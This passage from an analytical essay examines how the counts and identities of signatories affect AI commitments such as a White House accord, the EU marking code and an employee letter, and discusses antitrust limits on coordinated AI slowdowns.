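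The lack of new signatories is weak evidence against a bandwagon effect. The six existing signatories are about as prominent as they could be, so if famous names attracted other developers, at least one should have joined. But a month is a short time for a large company, and the accord appears to have no official register to sign.

### What three growing totals measure

The published totals count different things for the accord, the marking code and "Pacing the Frontier", the July 2026 letter from AI companies' employees.

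| List | Earlier total | Later total | Increase | What one more signature adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House accord | 6 companies | 6 companies | None reported | 16.7% |
| EU marking code | About 190 organisations | 266 organisations | About 40% | 0.4% |
| "Pacing the Frontier" | Over 1,100 people | 1,386 people | At most 26% | 0.07% |

#### Organisations that sign the marking code

The marking code gained about 76 signatories in the 16 weeks to 18 November, or roughly five a week. The AI Act's marking duties already applied for nearly all of that time, so the newcomers were not signing in advance. They may have finished their legal reviews late or learned late that the duties covered them.

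The 266 signatories are few compared with the number of organisations that could sign. The EU has more than 30 million businesses. Even if only one in a thousand of them used AI in a way the code covers, the signatories would be less than 1% of those eligible. A company that looked only at this share would feel little pressure to join.

A news site might feel more pressure from the other news sites on the list. These include 15min, Delfi and Lrytas, three of Lithuania's most popular news sites, and the smaller Bernardinai.lt. Several Greek news sites are also listed, including Dimokratia.gr and Eleftheria.gr. An editor in Vilnius whose three main competitors have signed is in much the same position as a frontier developer watching its rivals, even though the full list has hundreds of names.

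The news sites in these clusters may have copied one another, but a trade association or a shared lawyer may instead have recommended the code to all of them, and some sites may have the same owner. The clusters are still a place to look for a peer effect. If the Commission published the date of each signature, a researcher could check whether, once one news company in a country signs, others there tend to follow sooner than companies in similar industries elsewhere.

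#### Employees who sign a letter

Having many signatories can protect people who sign a letter criticising their industry. If an employer punished ten signatories at random, a person on a list of 20 would have a 50% chance of being punished, compared with 0.7% on a list of 1,386. An employee who sees the count growing might therefore sign even if no close colleague has. Large numbers don't protect a company in this way if an official or a court is concerned mainly with the largest developers.

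The letter's 1,386 signatories could be a large share of the researchers at frontier laboratories or a tiny share of their companies' staff, since Google's parent company alone employs well over 100,000 people, most of whom don't train AI models. The total also doesn't show how the signatories are divided among laboratories, which matters because 700 signatories from one company would put more pressure on its executives than 700 spread over ten companies.

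The letter was addressed to the government, but it may also have influenced the signatories' employers. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that high-ranking employees were among those who signed and that the letter acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. About two months later, Amodei made a similar argument and several rivals agreed. These executives may have been listening to their staff, but they were also reacting to the attack on Hugging Face in July, which could have led both employees and executives to the same conclusion.

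### Limits from competition law

A few laboratories can easily talk to one another, which also creates a legal problem. The Sherman Act, the main American competition law, prohibits companies from making agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that a joint promise to slow AI development could count as an agreement to restrict output or innovation.

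Four paying users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, SpaceXAI and Google on these grounds on 18 September 2026. They claim the companies made most of their agreement on 12 September, when Amodei published his essay and Altman, Musk and Hassabis publicly supported it. They also cite the employees' letter as an early sign of coordination. CBS News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal deal* quotes their argument that competitors may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous".

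Nobody has yet proved these claims, and executives who praise a rival's essay have not necessarily agreed to do anything. But in his response that day, Altman also matched Anthropic's promise on outside evaluators. If a company's lawyers think a public reply could be used as evidence against it, they may advise its executives to stay silent the next time a rival makes an offer.

The plaintiffs don't object to a company slowing down by itself. The legal difficulty is therefore with conditional commitments, which would help a laboratory most when it is afraid to act alone. A promise to pause only if named rivals pause looks much more like an agreement between competitors than a separate promise by each company. Alaga and Schuett's proposal for coordinated pauses has the same problem. Even if an outside body passed on the warning about a dangerous model, as they suggest, the rivals would still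 be following a plan they had agreed in advance.

The US Supreme Court rejected a safety defence in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to dangerous construction. The Court held that companies cannot justify an agreement by claiming that competition itself is harmful. But the case concerned prices, and a court might be more lenient towards laboratories that agree on how to test for biological weapons risks.

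#### What officials have said

Amodei asked the government for a narrow waiver for certain safety conversations. Koenig (2026), in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, reported in October that AI companies had asked Congress and regulators for a much broader exemption covering a coordinated slowdown. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, made the "moat-digging" remark, suggesting that large companies might use regulation and an exemption together to keep out smaller rivals.

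Several officials think an antitrust exemption is unnecessary for ordinary safety work. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that Stanley Woodward, the head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, invited laboratories to bring him specific concerns. Jonathan Kanter, a former head of the division, said the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security.

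Their model is a 2014 policy that allows companies to share technical details of cyberattacks, such as the signs of a particular piece of malware. Mondaq notes that the policy offers little help with agreements about when to release an AI model or how fast to develop the next one. An existing law on joint research gives only partial protection, mainly by reducing the damages that participants might have to pay. The question was still open in mid-November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) invited contributors to debate whether coordinated slowdowns need special protection.

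The White House accord carries less antitrust risk than a joint pause because it concerns audits and internal controls. But its signatories agreed to meet regularly to set standards, which Crowell & Moring identifies as a possible antitrust concern. Musk said the executives had agreed to grade one another's homework. If that means inspecting rivals' unreleased models, they could learn about rivals' plans as well as the models' safety. An independent auditor could inspect the models without passing on those plans.

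The marking code is unlikely to cause similar trouble with competition regulators, because an airline, a bank and a Lithuanian newspaper that all agree to label AI-generated images are not dividing a market between them. When six companies with much of the frontier market promise to slow down, however, each major signatory they add could make a regulator more suspicious, even as it makes the promise more effective.

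### Whether names matter more than numbers

The number of signatories leaves out most of the information in a small list. If three of six developers have signed, there are 20 possible combinations of signatories, and a seventh developer might find some of them reassuring and others worthless. It would probably care a great deal whether its closest competitor had signed.

Some of the evidence supports this view. Altman responded to a single company. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance closed after its largest members left, although more than 100 banks were still on its list. When the White House list more than doubled in September 2023, most of the new signatories were not frontier developers, and Apple showed no sign of responding.

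But well-known signatories also often fail to attract others. Apple signed the White House commitments a year after its four main rivals. Microsoft did not sign the 2026 accord, although Google, a close competitor, and OpenAI, in which it has a large stake, had signed. Meta refused to sign the general-purpose AI code, which almost all its main American rivals signed. Well-known signatories may have been necessary but not sufficient in some of these cases.

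The number of signatories can also matter in a small group. If six companies count equally and a commitment takes effect once four have signed, the fourth signature is important whichever company provides it. A developer that is the only one not to have signed may feel exposed even if it has never paid much attention to any particular signatory.

If names matter most, Amazon should be more likely to join the accord after Microsoft signs than after ten small software companies do. If the total matters most, the reverse should be true. Microsoft's signature would raise the count only from six to seven, but Amazon would lose the company most like it among those that stayed out. Ten small companies would raise the count to 16 without changing Amazon's position among its main competitors. So far, neither Microsoft nor such a group has signed.
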